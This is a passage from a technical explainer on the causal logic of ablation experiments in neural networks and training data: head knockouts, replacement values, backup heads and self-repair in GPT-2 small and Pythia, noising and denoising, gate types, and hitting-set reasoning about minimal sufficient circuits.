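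The skill may well have become redundantly supported, but the decline doesn't show this. As a model becomes more confident, the same shift in log-odds changes its loss less, whether its confidence comes from one source or many. Removing 1% of blocks at random is also a poor test of redundancy, because it leaves about 99% of every format in place. And each window begins with a model that has already learned from earlier text, which no removal within the window can undo. By the last window, earlier training had already produced most of the skill, so the new blocks may have had little left to add.

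The team removed whole formats only from the copy that solved 17 problems. They deleted all 3,200 blocks of worked examples out of 25,600 and trained on the rest for eight passes. The model then solved none of the 200 problems with any of three random seeds. When they removed 3,200 random blocks instead, it solved 148 on average. Removing the single-step facts reduced this to 126, and removing either of the other two arithmetic formats made a smaller difference that could have been chance.

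At that point in training, the worked examples as a group were necessary in context for the model to pass this test, although a random 1% of the blocks had little effect on its loss. The blocks may have been interchangeable, or each may have contributed a little, with the effects adding up over thousands of blocks. The worked examples were also the only format that matched the test, and the model went from 17 correct answers to none, so it may have lost the habit of writing solutions in that form rather than the ability to do the arithmetic. Testing it in the other formats, or briefly retraining it on the test format, would help show which of the two it lost.

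Deleting the worked examples from the copy that solved 174 problems would test whether the model still needed them. If it kept solving the problems, the earlier training would have made further worked examples unnecessary. If it began to fail, the new blocks would still have been maintaining the skill, despite their tiny individual effects. Neither result would show whether the other formats could have taught the skill, because the model had already seen many worked examples. Testing that would require training a model from scratch without any worked examples.

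## Knocking out parts of a trained network

In a knockout, researchers disable one component of a trained network while it runs and see how the output changes. Unlike removing training data, this doesn't alter what the network learned. It takes little computation because nobody has to train a new model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in under four minutes without a graphics processor.

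Knocking out a head takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of prompts and record its outputs.
2. Run it again on the same prompts, but overwrite the head's activation with a replacement value.
3. Let every later layer compute its own activations from the altered input.
4. Compare the two sets of outputs and average the difference over the prompts.

Knocking out a head is what *Causal Abstraction* calls a hard intervention, which fixes the value of one variable and leaves the rules for computing all the others unchanged. Because the later layers still run on the altered value, a knockout measures the effect of removing the head together with everything the later layers do in response.

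Researchers can easily knock out the wrong part of a network. Each head in a layer computes its own output, and a matrix then mixes these outputs before the layer adds them to the running total. To remove one head, researchers have to overwrite its output before the mixing. Huang found existing code that overwrote a slice of the layer's output after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a task of completing a repeated list of four words, the effects measured with this code had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

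Even a correct knockout may show only that a head is useful for many tasks. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Knocking one out cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. But in a larger rerun that compared the list task with arithmetic problems, the five heads were not reliably more specific to the list task than random heads.

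### What replaces the activation

A head's activation on a prompt is its average over many prompts plus its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. Researchers can also swap in the activation from a different prompt, which replaces the original information with information from that prompt.

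In an invented example, a head's activation is 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Later layers have learned to subtract the constant 10 and double the result, which gives the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value | Preference for "Mary" | Question tested |
|---|---|---|---|
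| None | 11 | +2 | – |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | What if the head's activation were the same on every prompt? |
| Swapped | 9 | −2 | What if the head had processed the other prompt? |
| Zero | 0 | −20 | What if the head had no output at all? |

Zero ablation does by far the most damage here, but almost all of the damage comes from removing the constant 10, which carried no information about the names. The later layers never received a value near zero in training, so their response to it is unrelated to the head's normal function.

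Zero is an equally arbitrary replacement value in real networks, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. The mean can be unnatural too, since it may be a value that no actual prompt produces. Swapped values are natural, but they can push the network towards a wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, and swapping reduced accuracy the most for this reason. Another option is to search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

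Researchers who claim that a head is necessary should therefore state what they replaced its output with. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large performance drop after zeroing a head as evidence only of "necessity under complete removal".

### Mary, John and the backup heads

Much of what researchers know about knockouts comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this ability with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Late heads called "name movers" contribute most directly, by copying the right name to the end of the sentence. Other heads help keep them from copying the repeated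 name, "John".

The usual measure is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. A margin of 2.57 means the model assigns "Mary" about 13 times the probability of "John", because e^2.57 ≈ 13.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name more strongly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between the layers of a larger model, Chinchilla, and named it the Hydra effect. That same year, McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. With the name movers gone, this copy-suppression head has less to suppress, so it lowers the score by less, which makes up for some of the loss. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced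 part of this self-repair to the rescaling of the running total before the output, and part to a few late neurons. They concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

### Removing heads together with their backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, which it calls the primary heads. These heads had been adding about 2.5 to the margin directly, but knocking out all three reduced it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, so the model still gave "Mary" about ten times the probability of "John". When the team also knocked out the eight known backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Mueller argued that single tests would miss this kind of redundancy.

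To find backups systematically, the team measured how much more each head matters once the primary heads are gone:

score(u) = E(u, primary heads removed) − E(u, network intact)

E is the size of the effect of knocking out head u. For each prompt, the team measure the change in every word's logit and take the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. They then average this variance over the prompts to get E. A change that is the same for every word has no variance, so it rightly adds nothing to E, since it wouldn't alter the probabilities.

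Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of a single head in the intact network may not be enough to identify a backup. A simplified version of their example has the output

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the same for a backup head. A third head, n, is active but does not affect the output at all.

| | Nothing else removed | Backup also removed | Irrelevant head also removed |
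|---|---|---|---|
| Primary heads present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary heads removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the backup and the irrelevant head can have the same activation, small changes to either have no effect, and removing either leaves the output at 1. Any score based on these three measurements must rate them equally, and only the second row distinguishes them.

In GPT-2 small, the team ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set to test whether the eight known backups would come near the top. The ranking scored 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact network scored 0.665, and guessing would score 0.5. Measuring each head's importance only after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the ranking's accuracy came from comparing the network before and after the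 removal. The results were at least as good when the team replaced activations with means or swapped values instead of zeros.

Removing any three important heads might have exposed the same backups. To check, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When the team removed these sets instead of the primary heads, the score for identifying the backups was about 0.40, no better than guessing.

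The list of known backups came from knocking out name movers, so it could favour a method that does the same. The team therefore drew up a second list of five heads without knocking anything out, based on where each head attends, what it copies and how little it normally contributes. Their score reached 0.983 on this list, higher than on the first, while single knockouts reached 0.444.

The proof applies to a perfectly idle backup and to measurements of one head at a time. Real backups leave other traces, and ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the primary heads reached 0.93 without removing any heads. The new score was also weaker outside this circuit. It agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

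### Knockouts as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a knocked-out component were already responding to its signal in the normal network, and that the knockout only makes this response visible. They therefore reject the idea that backups become active only when another component fails.

They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If a component's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

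λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is a full swap. In the invented example with activations of 11 and 9, setting the head's activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × (10 − 0) / (9 − 11) = −10. This looks like switching the head off, but the dose is ten times as strong as a full swap to the activation for the opposite answer.

With other replacements, too, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. Replacing an activation with the mean gives a dose close to 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose activations barely differ. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two name mover heads in GPT-2 small and found that the mean fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs with one head and 40% with the other. An activation from a random prompt tends to give a dose near +1 or −1, depending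 on whether that prompt has the same answer.

For their main experiments, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The team changed the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution E of other components further along. E is how much the preference for the right verdict falls when they replace a component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, at the same strength of dose. They found roughly

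E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is the slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the main signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line gives a contribution of about −0.94 at the normal dose, −0.22 at the midpoint and +0.51 after a full swap. This neuron normally works against the right verdict, and its opposition shrinks as the main signal does.

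Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law, meaning that their slopes were reliably different from zero. A nonzero slope does not make a response linear, so the team fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slightly curved lines explained more, and responses levelled off beyond a full swap, so the law is a good approximation within a limited range.

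The team repeated the test on GPT-2 small by changing the dose on two name movers. Ten heads from the published circuit were in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. Most of the seven were backup heads, but the copy-suppression head had a slope seven times as steep as any other. Two of the other three hardly responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the team also controlled the copy-suppression head.

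### Switching on or already active

The steady slope that Ahmad and colleagues found is also compatible with a backup that is idle in the normal network. They reason that a backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level. But in Gong and colleagues' formula, the backup contributes 1 − q when a fraction q of the primary signal remains. Its contribution is a straight line with a negative slope, so it would count as a counterweight, even though it contributes nothing in the normal network and opposes nothing.

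What separates the two readings is the component's contribution before anyone interferes:

| Component | Contribution in the normal network | Contribution after the main signal is lost | Effect of removing only this component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | None | Positive | No change |
| Opposing component | Negative | Less negative, or positive | Margin rises |
| Part-time helper | Positive | More positive | Margin falls |

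On average, the known backup heads in GPT-2 small helped produce the answer in the intact network and helped more after the primary heads were knocked out. Gong and colleagues found that knocking out one backup lowered the margin by 0.046 in the intact network and by 0.102 without the primary heads. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team turned down the primary heads in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew in size by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold. These results support Ahmad and colleagues' view that the response is gradual and already under way in the normal network. They don't support the further claim that the backups had been opposing the answer, although an average over eight heads could hide one or two that did.

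Weaker opposition also seems to matter. After the knockout, the combined contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the copy-suppression head, rose from −0.77 to +0.39. This change was slightly larger than that of the eight backups.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of response separately. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John in six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 from the margin directly. The loss that remains is whatever the rest of the network doesn't make up:

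| Pythia model (parameters) | Removed directly | Made up by weaker suppression | Made up by other attention heads | Made up by other changes | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

A negative loss means that the margin rose. In the smallest model, most of the recovery came from weaker suppression. In the next model, none of it did, and other heads more than made up for what was removed. In the largest model, most of the loss remained. A knockout that seems harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one.

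The two responses also had different triggers. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but let it reach the rest of the network. The suppression heads still weakened, while the backup heads hardly responded. Suppression therefore seems to depend on the name signal itself, while the backup heads seem to respond to wider changes that follow its loss. This counts against Ahmad and colleagues' suggestion that self-repair has a single explanation. They also concede that their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which some components switch on only after a knockout.

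### What self-repair means for causes

If an idle backup replaces a name mover, this is pre-emption. Like Suzy's stone, the name mover caused the answer in the normal run, even though the but-for test finds little or no effect. The backup did not cause the answer in that run, but eliminating the behaviour requires removing it too. A part-time helper is different because it was already one of the causes.

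In a network, researchers can apply Halpern's test directly by holding other components at their actual values. After removing the primary heads, Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. In the smallest Pythia model, disabling the retrieval heads had slightly raised the margin, so by the but-for test they contributed nothing. But when Gupta and colleagues froze both the suppression heads and the main backups, disabling the retrieval heads lowered the margin by 0.73.

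If the repair comes from weaker suppression, a small effect can mean that the part's direct and indirect effects partly cancel. Suppose a thermostat runs a cooler, which takes away 10 degrees, only while a heater is adding 25. Switching off the heater also stops the cooler, so the room loses only 15 degrees, even though nothing has taken over the heater's job. The heater's direct effect is 25 degrees and its total effect is 15. Similarly, a name mover raises the score of "Mary" directly and lowers it indirectly, because the suppression head responds to the name mover's output. An ordinary knockout of the name mover measures the total effect, and freezing the suppression head during the knockout isolates the direct effect.

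Freezing can also mislead, because a suppression head frozen at its normal strength keeps suppressing a name that the name movers no longer supply, which would not happen in ordinary use. Lee and Bareinboim illustrated this risk with their example of a lamp and its two circuits.

Removing a backup head along with the name movers makes the model worse at the task, while removing a head that still suppresses the right name makes it better.

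### Sudden removal and removal before training

Self-repair happens within a single run of the network, using its existing weights. It can't replace retraining, so knocking out a part after training can give a different result from removing it before training, as seemed to happen with DETR's encoder.

Biologists have met a similar discrepancy. They can disable a gene permanently, which they call a knockout, or suppress it temporarily in an embryo. Confusingly, the permanent knockout is the one that resembles removing a component before training. In zebrafish, permanent mutants often look healthier than animals with the same gene temporarily suppressed, and many researchers blamed the difference on toxic side effects of the suppressing agents. *Genotype to Phenotype* recounts how Rossi and colleagues (2015) tested that explanation by comparing the two methods on *egfl7*, a gene involved in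 blood vessel growth. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) write in *Genetic compensation* that the mutants had compensated for the missing gene and the temporarily suppressed animals had not. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* describes a second case, in which mutant fish made more of a closely related muscle protein.

The fish compensate with a response they already have, while a retrained network has to learn a replacement. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* explains that the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene can activate related genes. The same review says that side effects do explain many of the discrepancies, and that compensation can vary with a fish's age.

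In a network, the reason for the discrepancy is that training changes a component only while there is still error to reduce. Suppose that the correct output is 1, and that a network adds together the outputs of two components that both start at 0. Each training step raises both in proportion to the remaining error, but the first learns nine times as fast:

| Procedure | First component | Second component | Output |
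|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Normal training, then knock out the first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Remove the first, then train | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second component could have learned to do the whole task, but the first removed most of the error before the second had learned to, which is a case of pre-emption during training. In the finished network, the first component is necessary in context because the second has stopped learning, but it isn't necessary if the weights can still change. In Mackie's terms, knocking out a component after training and removing it before training have different causal fields. A knockout holds the trained weights fixed, whereas removal before training fixes only the network's design, the data and the training procedure.

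The opposite disagreement is also possible. A component might help others to learn early in training and then become redundant. Knocking it out of the finished network would then have no effect, but training without it would fail.

Removing an attention head before training is different from removing it afterwards, because heads in the same layer of an untrained transformer differ only in their random starting weights and none has yet become a name mover, a head that copies names. If researchers left out the three heads that become GPT-2 small's main name movers and trained the model again from scratch, other heads would probably learn to copy names. That would show that the model doesn't need those three particular heads. To test whether it needs name movers at all, researchers would have to keep every head from learning to copy names during training.

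## Removing in combination and adding back

In the invented chess example, the model shows the behaviour if and only if its training mix includes either the full course or both the rulebooks and the game records. Removing any one source from the full mix doesn't eliminate the behaviour, but removing the course along with either of the other sources does. Removing the rulebooks and game records together doesn't, because the course is still there.

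The rule for single removals extends to groups. If adding an item never blocks the behaviour, removing a group eliminates the behaviour exactly when the group includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Computer scientists call such a group a hitting set.

The rule also works in reverse. The smallest removals that eliminate the behaviour are {A, C} and {B, C}. The smallest collections that share a member with both are {C} and {A, B}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets. A researcher who knows all the smallest eliminating removals can therefore work out every minimal sufficient set without testing any of those sets on its own.

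*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves a version of this for circuits. The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every group whose removal breaks that behaviour (a minimum hitting set). In small image classifiers, the researchers searched for such groups of up to three components and used them to calculate a minimum size for any working circuit. Some of the circuits they had found by other methods were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit could have worked.

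### What each design finds

The run counts in this table include the unmodified mix, or for additions the mix with none of the sources:

| Design | Result in the chess example | Runs for n sources | Runs for 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each source from the full mix | No source makes a difference | n + 1 | 21 |
| Add each source to a mix with none of them | Only the course produces the behaviour | n + 1 | 21 |
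| Remove each source and each pair | {A, C} and {B, C} eliminate the behaviour | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Test every combination (full factorial) | The whole formula | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

With only three sources, removing two is the same as adding one, so the first two designs together already cover all eight mixes. That is a peculiarity of small examples. Suppose that the course comes in two volumes, C and D, and that a model needs both:

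E ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D)

Suppose four sources form two separate recipes for a behaviour, each needing two sources. Removing any single source leaves one recipe intact, and adding any single source completes neither. A researcher could do all ten runs (two baselines, four removals and four additions) and see no source make any difference. Removing pairs solves this, since four of the six pairs break both recipes. With a third separate recipe, removing pairs would also fail, because at least one recipe would remain intact.

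For a behaviour that comes in degrees, a factorial design with two sources gives a measure of how they interact:

interaction = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

A negative interaction means that the sources partly replace each other, a positive one means that each helps the other, and zero means that their contributions add up. Shao and colleagues' translation study comes close to such a design. For the parallel and code-switching documents, the interaction in average BLEU score is 22.3 − 20.2 − 12.4 + 9.8 = −0.5, so their contributions seem to be nearly additive. However, the full set also contained some bilingual documents of neither kind, and single runs could easily differ by half a point by chance.

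### Cheaper searches

Another option is to remove items one at a time, putting an item back only if the behaviour disappears without it. This takes n + 1 runs. In the chess example, testing the rulebooks, the game records and the course in that order leaves only the course, while starting with the course leaves the rulebooks and game records. Both results are minimal sufficient sets, but neither search reveals the other set. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C4 — Minimality* describes a similar procedure for circuits and tells researchers who find two minimal circuits to report both.

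A binary search needs even fewer runs. If the items are added one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is absent at the start and present at the end, so at least one addition must make it appear. Testing the halfway point shows which half must contain such an addition, and repeating this narrows the search to one item. With 20 sources, this takes about five runs after the first two. If the order is A, B, C, the search finds the game records, which produce the behaviour once the rulebooks are there.

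The result is one of Baumgartner and Falk's difference-making pairs, so it shows that the item is at least an INUS condition. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call the corresponding object in a network a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit works, and researchers know one component whose removal would break it, but it may contain many others that do nothing.

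Removing items in sequence can go wrong if some of them interfere with each other. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a circuit has three components. One has the value x₂ and the other two both have the value x₁, where each x is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1. The output should equal x₂, and it always does because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so all three look indispensable, but the output is still correct for every input if both copies of x₁ are removed.

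### Noising and denoising

Researchers often remove and add back information inside a network by swapping activations between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a normal prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and an altered one, "The Louvre is in". In noising, researchers run the model on the normal prompt but overwrite a component's activation with its value from the altered one. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the original activation was necessary to maintain the answer. In denoising, they run the model on the altered prompt but restore the component's activation from the normal one. If the model then answers "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

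Both tests detect only components whose activity differs between the prompts. Components that recognise a question about a location do the same thing for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so neither test finds them. In Mackie's terms, they are part of the causal field.

A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer while performing only a small part of the computation that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head did with the original words. Restoring the head alone does not bring it back. Noising shows that the neuron, the head and both words are all necessary.

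Whether a circuit is sufficient can also depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four image models while replacing all other activations with zeros or averages. Depending on the model and the replacement, only 33% to 63% of these circuits still worked for every value the other activations could take over a continuous range of inputs. When the team checked the whole range during the search, they found circuits of similar size that all worked across it. For one model, this search took about an hour and a half per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search.

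### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use noising and denoising together to work out how several components combine to affect another. They distinguish three kinds of "gate". In an AND gate, the receiving component has its effect only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution. Their toy model has two attention heads as inputs and gives these outputs:

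| Gate | Both inputs | First input only | Second input only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both inputs and removes one. In the AND gate, removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising reveals that both matter. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1, so removing the inputs one at a time reveals neither. Denoising starts with neither input and restores one. This raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's at 0. The ADDER gate's output changes when either input is removed or restored.

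Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising tests and sort the connections between components. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

Most automated searches for circuits use only noising, and what they find in an OR gate depends on how they search. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does little harm, so it ends up with one input to the gate. Which input it keeps depends on the order in which it tries them. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, also finds one input, and its starting values determine which. EAP estimates each connection's effect with all the others still in place, and finds none of the inputs.

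The team tested their approach on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They first removed one or two connections to the same receiving component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this is weak evidence, because a connection gets that label only if noising it alone does little.

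They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone, as expected if noising misses some of the alternatives. When run by themselves, these two kinds of circuit performed about equally well, while circuits found by denoising alone did worse.

The combined method also gave more consistent results. The team extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, noising alone produced an average of about 22 more differences than the combined method with ACDC and 90 more with EdgePruning. With EAP it produced only about 5 more, but a search can also give consistent results by missing the same OR connections every time.

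The paper's account of the smallest useful circuits matches the hitting-set rule. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. To do the most damage when removed, it needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. The smallest circuit for one purpose can therefore lack connections that are essential for the other. This helps explain why a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds.

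The sorted connections also fit the known circuit for the Mary and John task. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, name movers needed input both from heads that suppress the repeated name and from heads that detect repeated patterns. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

### Shares and mismatched scales

The measured shares of the three gates depend on the search method. With ACDC, the numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections were nearly equal. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning found few AND connections too. All three methods ran on the same network, so we can't infer from these shares how common each kind of gate is in GPT-2 small. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, while AND and OR gates contributed similar amounts.

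Sorting also goes wrong if the two tests use different scales. If researchers keep many more connections from noising than from denoising, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabelled AND. To detect this, Chen and colleagues measure the extra damage from removing a second connection. Removing one connection disables a true AND gate, so removing a second should do almost no further damage. If it does a lot, some of the supposed AND connections are probably ADDER ones. They use a similar score to check the OR connections.

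The team tried this on the Mary and John task with a noising circuit of 100 connections and denoising circuits of 60 to 140. The AND score was worst when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and the OR score was worst when it was much larger. Both scores were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so the team kept them that way from then on.

But if the two circuits are the same size, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. Suppose a task used 60 AND, 20 OR and 40 ADDER connections. The correct noising circuit would have 100 connections and the denoising circuit 60. Making them the same size would leave out some real connections or add irrelevant ones. ACDC's similar counts for AND and OR may partly result from this choice.

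In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify other kinds of gate, such as XOR, which is active when exactly one of two inputs is. Changing either input alone changes the output whether both start on or both start off, so noising and denoising would each find both connections and the method would label them ADDER. Yet removing both inputs together would leave the output unchanged. Niels and Iván similarly point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that, by one standard measure, removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one.

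### Rich and bare training mixes

Removing a source from a rich training mix resembles noising, and adding it to a bare mix resembles denoising. Removal can miss sources that substitute for each other, such as 50 documents that state the same fact, while addition can miss sources that work only in combination. If a laboratory adds the rulebooks to ordinary web text and sees no benefit, the rulebooks may still help in a mix that includes the game records. If it adds the course and the model learns the behaviour, the course may still be redundant in a mix that already has the rulebooks and the game records.

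Even a bare mix needs some base corpus, because a model trained only on chess rulebooks would hardly learn English. If adding a source to that corpus produces the behaviour, the result shows only that the source is sufficient given that corpus. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, makes a similar point about experiments in which activating a group of neurons produces a behaviour, since neuroscientists almost never know everything else the behaviour required.

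To test whether a data source has a larger effect in a bare mix because substitutes are missing, researchers also need to keep that source's share of the data the same in both mixes.

### How hard the search becomes

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, and cleverer methods can't always avoid the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of each transformer layer. They define a necessary circuit as a hitting set, meaning a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit.

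Finding a necessary circuit of limited size is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Finding a circuit of limited size that is sufficient for one known input is NP-complete, so it belongs to that family. Finding one that is sufficient for all possible inputs falls into a class that researchers believe is harder still. Finding a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete for one input. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and researchers have ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation for the smallest circuits.

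These results concern the worst case, so some trained networks may be easier to search, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Searches without guarantees can still find useful circuits. For example, *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) looks for small sufficient sets of attention heads in language models with up to 10 billion parameters.

The problem is also manageable when researchers can narrow down the candidates. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a chosen group is feasible if the group is small. With co-ablation, Gong and colleagues narrow the search by removing a known group of heads and then testing the others one at a time. For training data, researchers could sort 20 sources into four groups, test all 16 combinations, and then divide up the groups that matter. Sources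 that might replace each other should go in the same group, because otherwise removing one group leaves the substitute in another.

### A proposed INUS test for circuits

Mechanistic Validity, a project that sets standards for judging claims about circuits, has proposed a direct test based on Mackie's analysis. Its page *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* describes a script that would search for all the minimal sufficient sets of components and count how many of those sets include each component. In May 2026, the page listed the script as "a stub awaiting implementation", so the project had no results from the test.

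The page gives conflicting interpretations of the number of minimal sufficient sets a component belongs to. In one place, it describes components in several sets as more broadly necessary and those in only one as more replaceable. In another, it describes components in many sets as "harder to kill" because other routes exist, and those in only one as critical points of failure. The chess example contradicts the second interpretation, because each source belongs to exactly one minimal sufficient set, yet the behaviour persists after the removal of any one source.

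The count can't settle the matter without the total number of sets:

| Formula for E | Sets that contain A | Total sets | Effect of removing only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | 1 | 1 | E disappears |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ C | 1 | 2 | E survives |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ D) | 2 | 2 | E disappears |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ D) ∨ C | 2 | 3 | E survives |

The question is still whether A belongs to every set. Even if a component appears in many sets, with many possible partners, the behaviour could still depend on it entirely.

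In 2021, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues described a comparable search over a model's inputs in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. Their method lists the minimal sufficient combinations of input features and reports what share of the cases with a given outcome those combinations cover. In the chess example, five of the eight mixes produce the behaviour. The course covers four of them, the rulebooks and game records together cover two, and the full list covers all five. Watson and colleagues argue that such a list is more informative than Shapley values, which average over many combinations. They say the search is feasible for a moderate number of features, but a language model has far more components than that.

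### Matching designs to claims

The claims in this table assume that the runs match in every other relevant respect and that chance differences between them are small. The claims about minimal sufficient sets also assume that adding an item never blocks the behaviour.

| Design | Strongest claim it can support | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item from the full set | If the behaviour disappears, the item is necessary in context | Calling an item irrelevant because the behaviour survives |
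| Add one item to a bare set | If the behaviour appears, the item is sufficient given that background | Dismissing an item that needs a partner |
| Binary search | The item is at least an INUS condition | Treating the first item found as the main cause |
| Remove items in sequence | The items left form a minimal sufficient set | Assuming that there is no other such set |
| Remove items in pairs | The behaviour needs at least one of the two items in this setup | Missing a third alternative |
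| Noising and denoising together | Between these two prompts, the inputs act as partners, alternatives or separate contributors | Mislabelling connections because the scales don't match or the gate is of another kind |
| Full factorial | The complete formula for the tested items in this setup | Applying the formula where the background differs |
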